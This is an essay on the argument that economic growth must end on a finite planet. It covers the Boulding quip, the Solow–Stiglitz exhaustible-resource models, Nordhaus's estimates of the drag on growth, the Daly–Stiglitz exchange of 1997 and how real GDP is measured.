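# Infinite growth in a finite world: how strong is the argument against long-run economic expansion?

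## The argument and the premise it leaves out

Economic growth is a lasting rise in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it with real GDP (gross domestic product), the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year, adjusted for inflation. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, and many institutions are built on the assumption that it will keep growing. The physicist Thomas Murphy (2022) lists interest rates, mortgages, pension plans and social insurance as examples in *Limits to economic growth*.

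According to a popular argument, growth must end because the Earth is finite. Murphy points out that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill all thought growth was temporary because they saw land as the ultimate resource. In Arizona State University's *The myth of infinite growth on a finite planet* (2019), Christopher Jones, who teaches there, argues that economists dropped the idea only in the mid-twentieth century, when Robert Solow built a theory of growth that left out land. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used computer simulations of the world economy, then brought the idea to a mass readership. More recently, Global Issues' *Economic Growth is the Wrong Metric for Our Time* (2025) applies it to artificial intelligence, on the ground that faster technology would only exhaust finite materials sooner.

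### A saying and its versions

Most people meet the argument as a joke that anyone who thinks exponential growth "can go on forever in a finite world" must be a madman or an economist. The joke is usually credited to Kenneth Boulding (1910–1993), himself an economist, at a hearing of the US Congress in 1973, but whether he coined it in that form is unsettled. According to an account on the website of Tim Jackson, the economist who wrote *Prosperity without Growth*, Boulding gave evidence in person. Wikiquote's *Kenneth Boulding* lists the line only as one that the printed hearings attribute to him. Garson O'Toole (2019), in *Anyone who believes exponential growth can go on forever*, reported a close match dated only "Fall 1973", two more citations from October and November of that year, and a partial match from Boulding in 1953. The joke was therefore circulating by the autumn of 1973, and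 Boulding had said something similar twenty years earlier.

The changes in the wording of the saying attributed to Boulding matter more than who said it. The broadcaster David Attenborough (2011), in *People and Planet*, a lecture to the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), credited Boulding with a version about indefinite growth "in anything physical". (The lecture is poor evidence of what Boulding said, because Attenborough called him President Kennedy's environmental adviser but dated the remark to forty-five years earlier, when Kennedy had been dead for three years.) The RSA's *The understandable madness of economic growth* (2012) repeated the line from the lecture without those three words. Noah Smith (2024), in *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, describes Attenborough's favourite version as being about "infinite growth in a finite environment", which also omits them. The saying is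 close to a truism when limited to physical things, but dropping that limit extends it to GDP, which is not a physical quantity.

Boulding distinguished economic gains from growth in the use of materials. *The Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth* (Boulding, 1966) argued that in a closed economy, maintaining the same stock of goods, bodies and minds with a smaller flow of materials should count as a gain. In a later essay, Resources for the Future's *The stationary state*, Boulding expected a radical change in technology within 100 years, or 500 at most, after which people would live on solar energy and recycle nearly everything. Physical growth would be over by then, but knowledge and art could keep growing. Boulding also expected American productivity growth to fade, but attributed this to work moving into education, government and medicine, where productivity hardly rises, rather than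 to material limits. Interviewed in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), Boulding agreed that the sponsors of *The Limits to Growth* had found a real wolf, named "Finitude", but added that nobody could tell how far off it was, because nobody can predict future knowledge.

### From finite materials to finite output

Written out, the common form of the argument has four steps:

1. The Earth is finite, so it can supply materials and energy, and absorb waste, only up to some maximum rate.
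2. Therefore the use of materials and energy cannot grow forever.
3. Every economy needs some materials and energy.
4. Therefore the economy cannot grow forever.

The argument's weak step is its inference from limits on materials to limits on the economy. Growth in GDP is growth in value, and an economy's need for materials does not determine how much value it can draw from a given amount of them.

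Three quantities make the gap visible. Call the physical flow of materials and energy that an economy takes from nature each year, and returns as waste, its *throughput*, R. Call real GDP Y. *Value per unit of throughput*, v, is Y divided by R. It follows at once that

Y = v × R.

Output (Y) is output per unit of resource (v) times resource use (R), so (1 + growth of Y) = (1 + growth of v) × (1 + growth of R). When the rates are small, the growth of output is approximately the growth of v plus the growth of R. In Murphy's calculation for energy, world energy use has risen by about 2% a year and the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year, which together give the 3% growth of world output.

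The equation is true by definition, so it cannot by itself show whether output has a limit. It also holds separately for each physical flow. If R is measured in joules, v is dollars per joule; if R is measured in tonnes of copper, v is dollars per tonne of copper, and the two may change quite differently. A finite world puts a ceiling on R. Suppose that throughput can never exceed 100 units a year. If v can never exceed $50 a unit, output can never exceed $5,000 a year. If v has no ceiling and throughput stays at 100, output has no ceiling either, because it passes any given figure once v passes a hundredth of that figure. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that v is *bounded*, meaning that it never exceeds some fixed ceiling.

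People who use the argument sometimes assume such a premise without defending it. Attenborough's book, excerpted in Science Friday's *David Attenborough*, complains that every institution now wants GDP to climb, then asserts that, because the planet is finite, an economy can keep growing only by taking more "from elsewhere". That amounts to denying that v can rise for long, if at all. Others were more careful from the start. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Tomorrow a call for limited growth* (April 1974), an advocate of limits applied the limit to population and materials, and listed knowledge, music and theatre separately as things that grow without much use of natural resources.

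Jackson, a critic of growth, fairly summarises the economists' reply. They mean growth in value, which they think can be decoupled from material flows to any relevant degree, "if not literally forever". Another common reply is that humanity could settle other planets. This would raise the ceiling on R but leave the reasoning unchanged. Smith, who favours settling space, thinks this reply misses the point because growth often means using fewer resources than before.

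### What a rising v would have to look like

Hold throughput flat and let v rise by 1.5% a year. Today's values are set to 1.

| Years from now | Throughput (R) | Value per unit (v) | Output (Y) | Throughput behind each unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 47.5% of today's |
| 100 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 22.6% of today's |
| 500 | 1 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 0.06% of today's |

Growth continues throughout, with no extra materials or energy. Over 50 or 100 years, the required change is large but imaginable. Over 500 years, every tonne and every joule must come to support about 1,700 times the value it supports now, which is a different sort of claim. Even the 1.5% rate is generous. On Murphy's fit to the data, the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by 1.1% a year. At that pace, v would multiply by 1.7 over 50 years, 3.0 over 100 years and roughly 240 over 500 years.

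There are four ways for v to rise. Producers can replace a scarce input with a more plentiful one, or with labour, equipment and know-how. They can also deliver the same service with less. LED lamps, for example, give about ten times as much light per unit of electricity as incandescent bulbs. Buyers can shift their spending towards services that need little material, such as counselling or professional services. And firms can offer better goods or new ones. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) models consumers who get limited benefit from any single good but whose total benefit keeps rising as new goods arrive.

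Efficiency cannot do this work alone. No baker can make a loaf from a seventeen-hundredth of the flour. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion and that LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light, and expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses. Even a full tenfold gain would sustain growth of 1.5% a year for only about 155 years, and a threefold gain for about 74. After that, v could go on rising only if people came to value different things, or better things, that the same materials can provide. (How much of such a gain appears in real GDP is a further matter, since statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share in spending.)

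Murphy grants that money does not appear to be subject to the laws of physics, but still thinks v is bounded. Murphy argues that because people cannot do without food, energy and materials, these will never become nearly free, and the physical part of the economy can never shrink to a negligible share of spending. This may be right, but it is a claim about demand and prices, and it does not follow from the size of the planet.

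### Three different claims about the end of growth

According to *Prosperity with growth* (2015), the debate between economists and environmentalists has at times been "remarkably heated and ad hominem". This may be partly because the phrase "growth cannot go on forever" covers at least three claims, which need different evidence.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that physical throughput cannot grow forever. The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?* calls the finite-planet argument little more than a tautology, true as soon as one grants that growth is endless and the planet finite. That is a fair description of the claim about throughput, but it concedes too much when applied to GDP, because whether GDP can grow forever depends on v.

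*Value cannot grow at a constant rate forever.* This claim is much more doubtful as a matter of logic, though many economists would accept it. In *Limits to the growth debate*, Lincoln Gordon (1976) started from world output of about $900 a person and calculated that growth of 3.1% a year would raise it to $42,000 by 2100, $900,000 by 2200 and over $9 million by 2276. Gordon asked what incomes of that size could mean, and expected people's attitudes to money to change radically long before then, "entirely disregarding possible resource or environmental constraints". This doubt about endless growth concerns what people want, so it would apply even on an infinite planet.

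It also leaves room for growth at a falling rate. An economy with an output of 100 that adds 3 every year grows by 3% in the first year, by 0.75% a year after a century and by about 0.19% a year after five centuries, yet its output eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Output can also keep growing beneath a ceiling. The quantity 1 − 1/t is 0.9 when t is 10, 0.99 when t is 100 and 0.999 when t is 1,000; it rises forever and never reaches 1. Infinitely many steps can fit within a finite limit if they shrink fast enough, contrary to Attenborough's one-line version of the intuition, which heads The Independent's *Sir David Attenborough*: "You can't put infinity into something that's finite". So a proof that v is bounded would show only that output has a ceiling, which it might approach indefinitely at growth rates that soon become too small to notice.

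The claim that growth must stop soon enough to matter for decisions now is the one with consequences for policy, and it doesn't depend on whether growth could continue forever. Gordon held that ultimate limits to growth are "incontrovertible", but in the same article denied that there are global physical limits within any period that policymakers can plan for. Murphy disagrees. He thinks that growth in energy use is likely to end within decades, and that the economy as a whole would level off well under a century after physical growth ends.

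The best arguments for an early end to growth are about speed. RSA's article sets out one of them with the Ehrlich equation, I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact is the product of population, income per person and impact per unit of output. P times A is total output, and if throughput stands for impact, T is 1 divided by v, so the equation is Y = vR rearranged. When output rises, v must rise at least as fast or throughput goes up. In *relative decoupling*, throughput or emissions grow more slowly than GDP, while in *absolute decoupling* they fall as GDP grows. On Murphy's round figures, the world has achieved only relative decoupling for energy. To hold energy use flat with output growing at 3%, v would have to rise by 3% a year instead of 1%. The RSA article, which follows Jackson's book, concludes that absolute decoupling is incompatible with continued growth, at least in rich countries.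 That conclusion depends on measured rates and how far they can change, so it would be just as strong if the Earth were ten times its size.

Population complicates all three claims. Output per person grows at roughly the growth rate of v plus that of R, minus that of population. If throughput is flat and v rises by 1.5% a year, income per person rises by 1.5% a year when population is steady, but by only about 0.5% when population grows by 1%. If population shrinks, income per person can rise while total output stays flat. Most of Attenborough's lecture is about the number of people, where the case for a limit is strongest because each person needs food and space. Gordon made the same point by calculating that 4 billion people growing at 2% a year would become 48 billion by 2100 and 344 billion by 2200. But a limit on population limits total GDP only if income per person is also limited.

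Throughput can stay flat, as in the example, if the resource is a flow such as sunlight, which an economy can use at the same rate for as long as the sun lasts. Oil and ore are stocks, and no constant rate of extraction from a stock can last forever. An economy can still avoid running out by using less each year, for example 1% of whatever remains. Use then falls by 1% a year, and total use never exceeds the original stock. If v rises by 1.5% a year, output still grows by about 0.5%, but if v rises by less than 1%, output shrinks. For output to keep growing with a resource of this kind, v must keep rising faster than R falls, even as the yearly supply approaches zero.

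## Growth models with a finite stock of resources

In 1974, Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and the team of Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal each published a paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* working out when an economy that depends on a finite stock of a resource can sustain its output or keep growing. According to *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019), a history of the controversy that followed, *The Limits to Growth* had made Solow want to find out what economic theory implied about exhaustible resources.

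The papers all model an economy that makes output (Y) from capital (K, its machines, buildings and other equipment), labour (L) and a yearly flow (R) of a resource, such as oil or copper, drawn from a fixed stock. Each year people consume part of the output and turn the rest into new capital. A *production function* gives the output obtainable from any combination of inputs, and the papers' conclusions depend almost entirely on its form.

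Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, the working paper behind the 1974 article, set aside two cases because their answers were obvious. If the economy can produce without the resource, a finite stock is no obstacle. If output per unit of resource has a ceiling, a finite stock can yield only a finite total output, so the only level of consumption that can last forever is zero. Solow therefore studied an economy that needs the resource but has no ceiling on output per unit of it. He assumed there was no ceiling, without trying to prove it, to find out what else lasting prosperity would require.

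### How readily capital replaces a resource

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. If oil becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines, firms will use about 5% more machinery per barrel when σ is 0.5, and about 20% more when σ is 2. The table shows the output of a simple economy whose only inputs are capital and a resource, weighted equally.

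| σ | Production function | K = 1, R = 1 | K = 9, R = 1 | K = 99, R = 1 | K = 99, R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2KR/(K + R) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 1 | √(KR) | 1 | 3 | 9.95 | 0 |
| 2 | (½√K + ½√R)² | 1 | 4 | 30 | 24.75 |

When σ is 0.5, the finite-world argument holds. Output per unit of resource is 2K/(K + R), which approaches 2 as capital grows but never reaches it. With a stock of 100 units and no further supply, the economy cannot produce more than 200 in total.

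Technology can raise this ceiling only by making each unit of the resource more productive, whether or not it also makes other inputs more productive. If each unit can do the work of A units, the ceiling becomes 2AR. If A rises by 2% a year and R falls by 0.5%, the ceiling rises by about 1.5% a year, and output can rise with it. Making one machine do the work of ten does not raise the ceiling, because output would stay below it even with unlimited machinery.

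Hard substitution would also leave a mark on incomes. In competitive markets, the owners of the resource in this example would receive K/(K + R) of all income, which is 50% when K is 1, 90% when K is 9 and 99% when K is 99. Stiglitz, in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), edited by V. Kerry Smith, used this idea as a rough test. Land's share of income was once as high as 50% and had become much smaller, even though there were far more people for each acre. That is not what hard substitution alone would produce. But it does not show that substitution is easy either, because better farming may have increased the effective supply of land faster than population grew. (Direct estimates of σ for energy and materials are a separate body of work.)

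When σ is 2, the economy can produce without the resource. With 99 units of capital, it produces 30 units of output with one unit of resource and 24.75 with none, so losing the resource reduces output by about a sixth.

The borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, is the *Cobb-Douglas* production function, which Solow and Stiglitz relied on. The resource is essential, because output is zero without it. But output per unit of resource is √(K/R), which has no upper limit, so the amount of resource needed for a given output can shrink towards zero as capital grows. An economy with 100 units of capital can produce 1 unit of output from a hundredth of a unit of resource, and one with a million units of capital can produce the same from a millionth.

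### Constant consumption from a shrinking stock

Even then, success is not certain, because the economy has to build the extra capital from its own output before the stock runs down. Solow's version has a constant population, no technical progress and capital that never wears out. Output is K^a × R^b × L^(1−a−b), where K is capital, R is resource use and L is labour. Each exponent gives the percentage rise in output from 1% more of that input and, in competitive markets, the input's share of income. Solow proved that consumption can stay constant forever at a level above zero if and only if a is greater than b.

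The reason is easiest to see when output and investment are constant, so capital K grows by the same amount each year. To keep output constant as K rises, the economy needs a resource flow proportional to 1/K^(a/b). If a equals b, the yearly flow falls roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so any finite stock eventually runs out. If a is greater than b, the flow falls fast enough that its total over all time is finite.

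Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, capital is worth three years' output, and the economy invests 5% of output each year. After 60 years, capital has doubled and the economy needs only 1/64 as much of the resource each year as it did at the start. After 540 years, it has ten times the capital and needs a millionth of the original flow. Its total use of the resource over all time is only 12 times the first year's use. A stock that would last 12 years at the initial rate would therefore support the same consumption forever.

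That deduction follows correctly from the formula, but it is a good reason to doubt the formula. No economist has observed an economy in which ten times the equipment, built with known techniques, lets people make the same output with a millionth of the oil. Solow's theorem assumes that the Cobb-Douglas form holds at input levels far outside anyone's experience.

The assumption that capital lasts forever matters too. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) found that a constant rate of decay in produced capital undermines the result. If 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy cannot maintain capital worth more than 20 years' output, even if it invests everything it makes. Because capital has this ceiling, output must fall as the resource flow shrinks, unless technology improves.

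Two rules describe how an economy might follow Solow's path. An owner of oil can sell a barrel now and bank the money, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. If the net price (the price minus the cost of extraction) is $40 and the interest rate is 5%, the owner gains by waiting only if next year's net price will be more than $42. If owners expect less, they sell now, which pushes today's price down until waiting is worthwhile. As a result, the net price of an exhaustible resource in a competitive market rises at the rate of interest. This is *Hotelling's rule*, named after the economist Harold Hotelling. The rising price gives firms a reason to replace the resource with capital.

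*Hartwick's rule* is that society should invest all its resource rents, meaning the net price times the quantity extracted, in machines and other capital that people can make. John Hartwick proposed it in *Intergenerational equity and the investing of rents from exhaustible resources* (1977). Under Solow's assumptions, following the rule keeps consumption constant. In the example, the investment rate is 5% because rents are 5% of output. The rule sets how much each generation must invest to make up for the resources it uses. It cannot make capital a good substitute for the resource, so it does not prevent consumption from eventually falling if σ is below 1 and technology stands still.

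### Growth with technical progress

In the abstract of his 1974 paper, Stiglitz named three forces that offset a limited supply of resources: technical change, capital that replaces resources, and returns to scale (output that more than doubles when all inputs double). Of these, technical change does most of the work in the model. Output is

Y = e^(λt) × K^a × R^b × L^(1−a−b),

where the first term means that technical progress raises output by a rate λ each year even if no input grows. Population grows at rate n. Suppose the economy uses a fraction s of the remaining stock each year, so that yearly use falls at rate s.

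The growth rate of output is the sum of the contributions from technology and from each input:

growth of Y = λ + a × (growth of K) − bs + (1 − a − b)n.

If people invest a constant share of output, capital ends up growing at the same rate as output. Putting the growth of Y in place of the growth of K and collecting terms gives

growth of Y = (λ − bs + (1 − a − b)n)/(1 − a).

Subtracting n leaves growth per person:

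growth per person = (λ − b(n + s))/(1 − a).

Population growth lowers income per person because more people share a dwindling resource, and depletion lowers it directly. Both effects are proportional to b, the weight of the resource in production, which is small if the resource earns a small share of income. The table uses a = 0.3 and b = 0.05.

| Technical progress (λ) | Population growth (n) | Share of stock used each year (s) | Growth per person |
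|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0 | 0 | 1.71% |
| 1.2% | 0 | 0.5% | 1.68% |
| 1.2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.61% |
| 1.2% | 0 | 3% | 1.50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% | −0.04% |

Depletion at 0.5% a year lowers growth by about 0.04 percentage points. Without technical progress, the same economy shrinks, though very slowly. Income per person can grow whenever λ exceeds b(n + s). Since s can be arbitrarily small, the condition for keeping consumption per person from falling is essentially that λ/b exceeds n, which is Stiglitz's result. Couix explains λ/b as the rate at which technical progress augments the resource. With these numbers it is 24% a year, far faster than any human population grows.

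The 24% figure shows how generous the borderline case is, since no technology has made oil go 24% further every year. The figure is so high because, when σ is 1, progress anywhere in the economy has the same effect as a much larger improvement in the use of a resource with a small weight. That equivalence disappears when σ is 0.5. Such an economy would eventually need each unit of the resource itself to go about 2.2% further every year to match growth of 1.68% a year while resource use falls by 0.5% a year.

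The second row of the table shows v growing at the same 2.2%. After 500 years at that rate, annual resource use would be about 8% of its current level and annual output about 4,400 times its current level. Each unit of resource would support about 54,000 times as much value. The model allows this because its production function puts no ceiling on v and its rate of technical progress never falls.

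How fast to use up the stock is a matter of choice. Dasgupta and Heal ranked possible futures by adding up the well-being of every generation, with less weight on later ones. In his 1979 chapter in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, Stiglitz worked through a simple case of this approach, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The best s then equals the rate at which society discounts future well-being minus population growth. If that difference is 3%, society should use 3% of the remaining stock each year, so that at any moment the stock would last about 33 years at current rates of use. Growth per person is positive only if λ/b is greater than the discount rate. Without technical progress, a society that discounts the future will therefore let consumption fall in the long run, even where Solow's constant path was open to it. Such a decline would come from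 impatience, with no physical limit forcing it. (Dasgupta has since become a critic of growth models without limits, and his 2021 review for the British Treasury describes an economy that nature bounds.)

### Estimates of the drag on growth

In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) applied a formula of the same kind to the world economy, adding land as a fixed input. He gave labour a weight of 0.6, capital 0.2, and land and natural resources 0.1 each. If population grows at 1% a year and 0.5% of the remaining resources are used up each year, technical progress has to exceed 0.25% a year for income per person to rise. Technical progress in developed countries had historically been 1–2% a year.

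Nordhaus then estimated the drag from each source for 1980–2050. He compared output under the expected supply of the resource with what output would be if it were available in unlimited quantities at the current price.

| Source of drag | Reduction in growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 0.029 |
| Land | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
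| Total | 0.309 |

The total would reduce growth per person from 1.6% to 1.29% a year and leave world output in 2050 about 19% lower than otherwise. Some of the entries are rough. The energy figure came from a model Nordhaus built in the 1970s, and the minerals figure extended a detailed study of copper to other metals. The warming figure was a compromise between a few early studies. Nordhaus also left out tropical deforestation and the loss of genetic diversity, and called the results extremely tentative.

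Martin Weitzman, commenting on the paper in the same volume, thought its method understated the cost of pollution. A society can limit pollution by spending money on cleaning up or by producing less, and Nordhaus counted only the spending. Weitzman suggested that, on plausible assumptions, the true drag could be two or three times as large. Tripling the entry for local pollution would bring the total to about 0.4 points, which would not change the overall picture. In *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion* (1999), Weitzman used a different method, based on accounting for the value of mineral stocks, and estimated that running down oil and other minerals costs the world the equivalent of about 1% of consumption a year. Both results concern foreseeable costs and don't depend on whether v has a ceiling in the distant future.

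Nordhaus took the theoretical possibility of decline seriously as well. Under any of four "lethal conditions", an economy without the right kind of technical progress would stagnate or collapse. One is hard substitution for an exhaustible resource. (Nordhaus reserves the word "essential" for inputs with σ below 1, so a Cobb-Douglas resource would not qualify.) Another concerns waste. Suppose that each unit of output releases a fixed amount of a pollutant, that nature removes a fixed fraction of the accumulated pollutant each year, and that catastrophe follows if the accumulated amount passes a threshold. Sustainable emissions can then be no greater than what nature removes at the threshold, so output has a ceiling:

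maximum output = (fraction removed each year × threshold)/(pollution per unit of output).

Nordhaus illustrated this with carbon dioxide. If doubling its concentration caused catastrophe and emissions per unit of output could not be reduced, the world could sustain emissions of about 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, compared with 6 billion at the time, so world output could never rise more than about a quarter above its 1992 level. Nordhaus did not think these assumptions were realistic, but the example shows that a limit on waste can cap output as firmly as a limit on supplies, and that only technology that reduces pollution per unit of output can raise the cap. Higher prices would not solve the problem under any of the lethal conditions, because they can only signal an absolute scarcity, not remove it.

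### Daly's cake and the 1997 exchange

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen rejected the models on physical grounds. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), he described production as turning low entropy into high entropy, and so into waste. Entropy is roughly a measure of how much of a system's energy can no longer do work. His former student Herman Daly revived the criticism in a 1997 special issue of *Ecological Economics*. Its editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, explains that the editors gave Solow and Stiglitz the chance to respond because Daly's paper was almost a direct challenge to them.

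Georgescu-Roegen argued that capital cannot replace resources without limit because capital is made from resources, so building more machines would only exhaust the stock faster. Couix shows that this argument fails against the 1974 models. In them, all new capital comes out of total output, which takes resources to produce, so the equations already account for the resources that go into machines. In Solow's model, unlimited capital can be built from a finite stock because the formula allows each unit of capital to need less and less of the resource, so critics have to show why that is impossible.

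Georgescu-Roegen and Daly offered such a reason, which is that inputs play different roles in production. Flour and eggs become part of a cake, while the cook and the oven turn them into one. More cooks or a better oven can reduce the amount of flour wasted, but they cannot replace the flour. Daly complained that, with the Solow-Stiglitz function, one could make a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. The function does imply something like this. With a weight of 0.05 on ingredients, about 1,440 times as many cooks and kitchens would produce 1,000 times as much cake from the same ingredients. If output means the weight of cake, this violates the conservation of mass, because finished goods cannot weigh more than the materials that went into them.

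The Cobb-Douglas function is therefore wrong as a description of physical production. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that output in these models means the value of the services that goods provide, not their weight. More precise machines can also use plentiful materials to save scarce ones. By then, a soda can contained far less aluminium than it had a few years earlier, and an electronic calculator weighing a few ounces had replaced the pounds of machinery that statisticians once needed to run a regression.

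Stiglitz is right on the logic, since mass balance limits tonnes and not value. The thinner can is weak support for his case, though, because it is an ordinary gain in efficiency and the strength of the metal limits how thin a can could be. The calculator is better evidence, because its users wanted the answer to a sum, and the amount of metal required for that had no obvious minimum at the time. Both improvements are still finite, and no list of finite improvements can prove that value per kilogram has no upper limit.

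Robert Ayres, whom many would count as a critic of the standard view, sided with Stiglitz on this point. Couix reports that Ayres, commenting on the exchange, accepted that services have a material base but denied any finite limit on the services a given material could provide, because people can reuse, renovate and recycle it. His earlier model, in Ayres and Miller (1980), *The Role of Technological Change*, did put an upper limit on technical efficiency. Knowledge could replace scarce resources in that model, but all capital had to contain some finite quantity of the resource, and more was needed to replace what wore out. The two positions are compatible if a machine with a minimum weight can go on providing services of ever greater value, which is itself disputed.

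Daly made another point that neither Solow nor Stiglitz answered. A production function is supposed to describe what an economy can do with existing knowledge. At any moment people know a limited number of techniques, so output per unit of resource has a ceiling, however much capital they build. New techniques can raise the ceiling later, but that is technical progress, not substitution. Couix thinks Solow's model would lose its relevance if this distinction were accepted, since it has no technical progress and relies on substitution alone. Stiglitz's conclusion could survive with a different function, because technical progress drives it. Daly's objection seems right, and it is the most damaging one, because it means that saving and investment cannot offset depletion forever without new knowledge.

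The argument about entropy is weaker. Solow replied that the entropy law had no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly answered that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice and that energy conversion has limited efficiency. The law does have everyday consequences, as Daly said, but that doesn't mean economists should subtract something extra for it. Nordhaus entered entropy as zero in his estimates because the cost of using up fuels already includes it, and a separate charge would count the same loss twice. The sun also supplies the Earth with a vast flow of usable energy. Georgescu-Roegen himself observed that the whole terrestrial stock of natural resources was worth no more than a few days of sunlight.

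Georgescu-Roegen worried more about matter, which he believed dissipates irreversibly, as energy does. If so, Daly's proposed steady-state economy, with a constant population and stock of goods, would also eventually fail. Couix notes that this extension of thermodynamics became one of Georgescu-Roegen's most controversial claims, and that Daly's position implicitly requires rejecting it.

The replies also addressed the models' time horizon. Stiglitz wrote that the models were meant for "the next 50–60 years", and that although economists write them as if they extended to infinity, "no one takes these limits seriously". Several contributors to the exchange thought he had invented this horizon to escape criticism. That is unfair to Stiglitz, who had already set such very long-run problems aside in the 1979 volume, *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*. He called endless exponential growth obviously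 impossible there, because the mass of people would eventually exceed the mass of the Earth. Georgescu-Roegen attacked him in the same book for setting these problems aside. Solow is harder to defend because, as Couix points out, he had rejected exponential population growth in 1974 as unrealistic on a timescale appropriate to finite resources, which implies that his model was about the long run.

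If these models describe only the next half-century, the horizon Stiglitz gives, they address the claim that scarcity will end growth soon. They don't show whether growth can last forever, even though their equations run to infinity.

In his 1997 reply, Solow called substitution between renewable and non-renewable resources "the essence of the matter", but his 1974 model has a single exhaustible resource that only capital can replace. In 2009 he described a switch to renewable energy as a more realistic way to think about the very long run than his old calculation of constant consumption. Couix reads this as close to a concession. The switch is a substantial improvement either way, because with a lasting flow, resource use no longer has to shrink towards zero. If substitution is hard and one unit of the resource is available every year, output can stay close to 2 forever. It still cannot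 grow past 2 without technology that augments the resource, so renewable energy would secure the level of output more firmly than its growth.

### Possibility and prediction

Solow and Stiglitz refuted the claim that a finite stock of an essential resource must, by itself, bring an economy to a halt by building consistent model economies in which it does not. The models show that this outcome is possible under certain conditions, but they cannot show that the actual economy resembles them. In Nordhaus's formula, technical progress slightly above the threshold lets living standards rise indefinitely, while progress slightly below it leads to decay. He concluded that the dispute was "ultimately an empirical matter".

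Evidence about the present can settle only part of the question. A forecast over a few decades depends on how readily firms and consumers can economise on resources at levels of use not too far from today's, but a conclusion about the indefinite future depends on σ as the resource flow approaches zero. *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* illustrates this with two opposite cases. In one, substitution is easy now but becomes very hard once the resource is scarce, because the cheap replacements come first. In the other, substitution is hard now but becomes easy later, when scarcity makes it worthwhile to switch to an entirely different technology. An estimate of σ from past data is consistent with either case.

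Stiglitz put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that firms have few ways to replace scarce resources, that consumers will not shift to goods that need less of them, and that technical progress will help little. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts trouble in the near future. Over an unlimited future, though, the economists must also defend their own premise that v has no upper limit. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case.

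## What real GDP measures, and whether scarce necessities can stop it

Whether value per unit of throughput has a ceiling depends partly on what real GDP is. It sounds like an amount of goods, but nobody can add tonnes of steel to haircuts. Statisticians instead find how fast the quantity of each good has grown and average those rates, weighting each good by its share of total spending. This is *share-weighted growth*. With two goods,

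growth of real GDP = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2).

Suppose people buy only bread and haircuts, and spend 80% of their money on bread. If bakers make 5% more bread and barbers give 1% more haircuts, real GDP grows by 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. If a later generation spends 20% on bread and 80% on haircuts, the same increases in output raise real GDP by only 1.8%. Growth is lower because people have moved their spending to the trade whose output grows more slowly.

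Statisticians get the level of real GDP by multiplying these yearly growth rates together, starting from a reference year whose value they can set as they like. The level is therefore an index, and it can move far from any count of things produced. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) gives an example in which a new medicine appears every period. Its makers sell one unit at a price of 2 in the first period and one at a price of 1 in the second, after which the disease is gone and production stops. The economy always makes two units a period, and buyers always spend 3. But the two units people bought last period would cost only 2 at this period's prices, so real GDP grows by 50% every period. After ten periods, it is about 58 times as high.

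The arithmetic is sound, because buyers pay twice as much for the new medicine as for the old one it replaces, but it is less clear whether they are better off. In Horii's fuller model of goods that go out of date, people's satisfaction can stay constant while measured GDP grows, because each new good only makes up for the fading appeal of older ones.

GDP growth depends on tastes as well as technology. *Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and its Consequences* (2015) compares two imaginary islands that differ only in what people like. On both, productivity rises by 5% a year in a sector that initially makes up 98% of the economy. After 98 years, productivity in that sector is about 119 times its initial level, but GDP is growing by 2.5% a year on one island and 0.9% on the other.

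### The price of light

Measured growth also depends on how statisticians measure the quantity of a good. Suppose a household spends $10 on lamps this year and $10 ten years later, when lamps cost the same but give ten times as much light. The household's real consumption is unchanged if statisticians count lamps, but ten times as high if they count light, whose price has fallen by 90%.

*Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (Nordhaus, 1996) traces the price of light back to Babylonian times. Nordhaus chose light because illumination is the same service whether from an oil lamp or a light bulb. He found that traditional price indexes overstate the growth in the price of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, and so understate the growth in output by the same factor. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reproduces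 some of his efficiency figures. A candle made from whale wax gave about 0.1 lumens (the unit of light) per watt, an electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 gave 68. In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus called the sudden change after about 1800 "economic history in a nutshell" and said that improvements before then had been very modest.

Even an error this large in measuring one good has little effect on real GDP growth. A thousandfold understatement over 200 years comes to about 3.5% a year. If people spend 1% of their income on lighting, correcting the error adds only 0.035 percentage points a year to growth. The history of light matters more as a warning that other goods may be mismeasured too, since, as Nordhaus notes, most of what people now consume did not exist in 1800.

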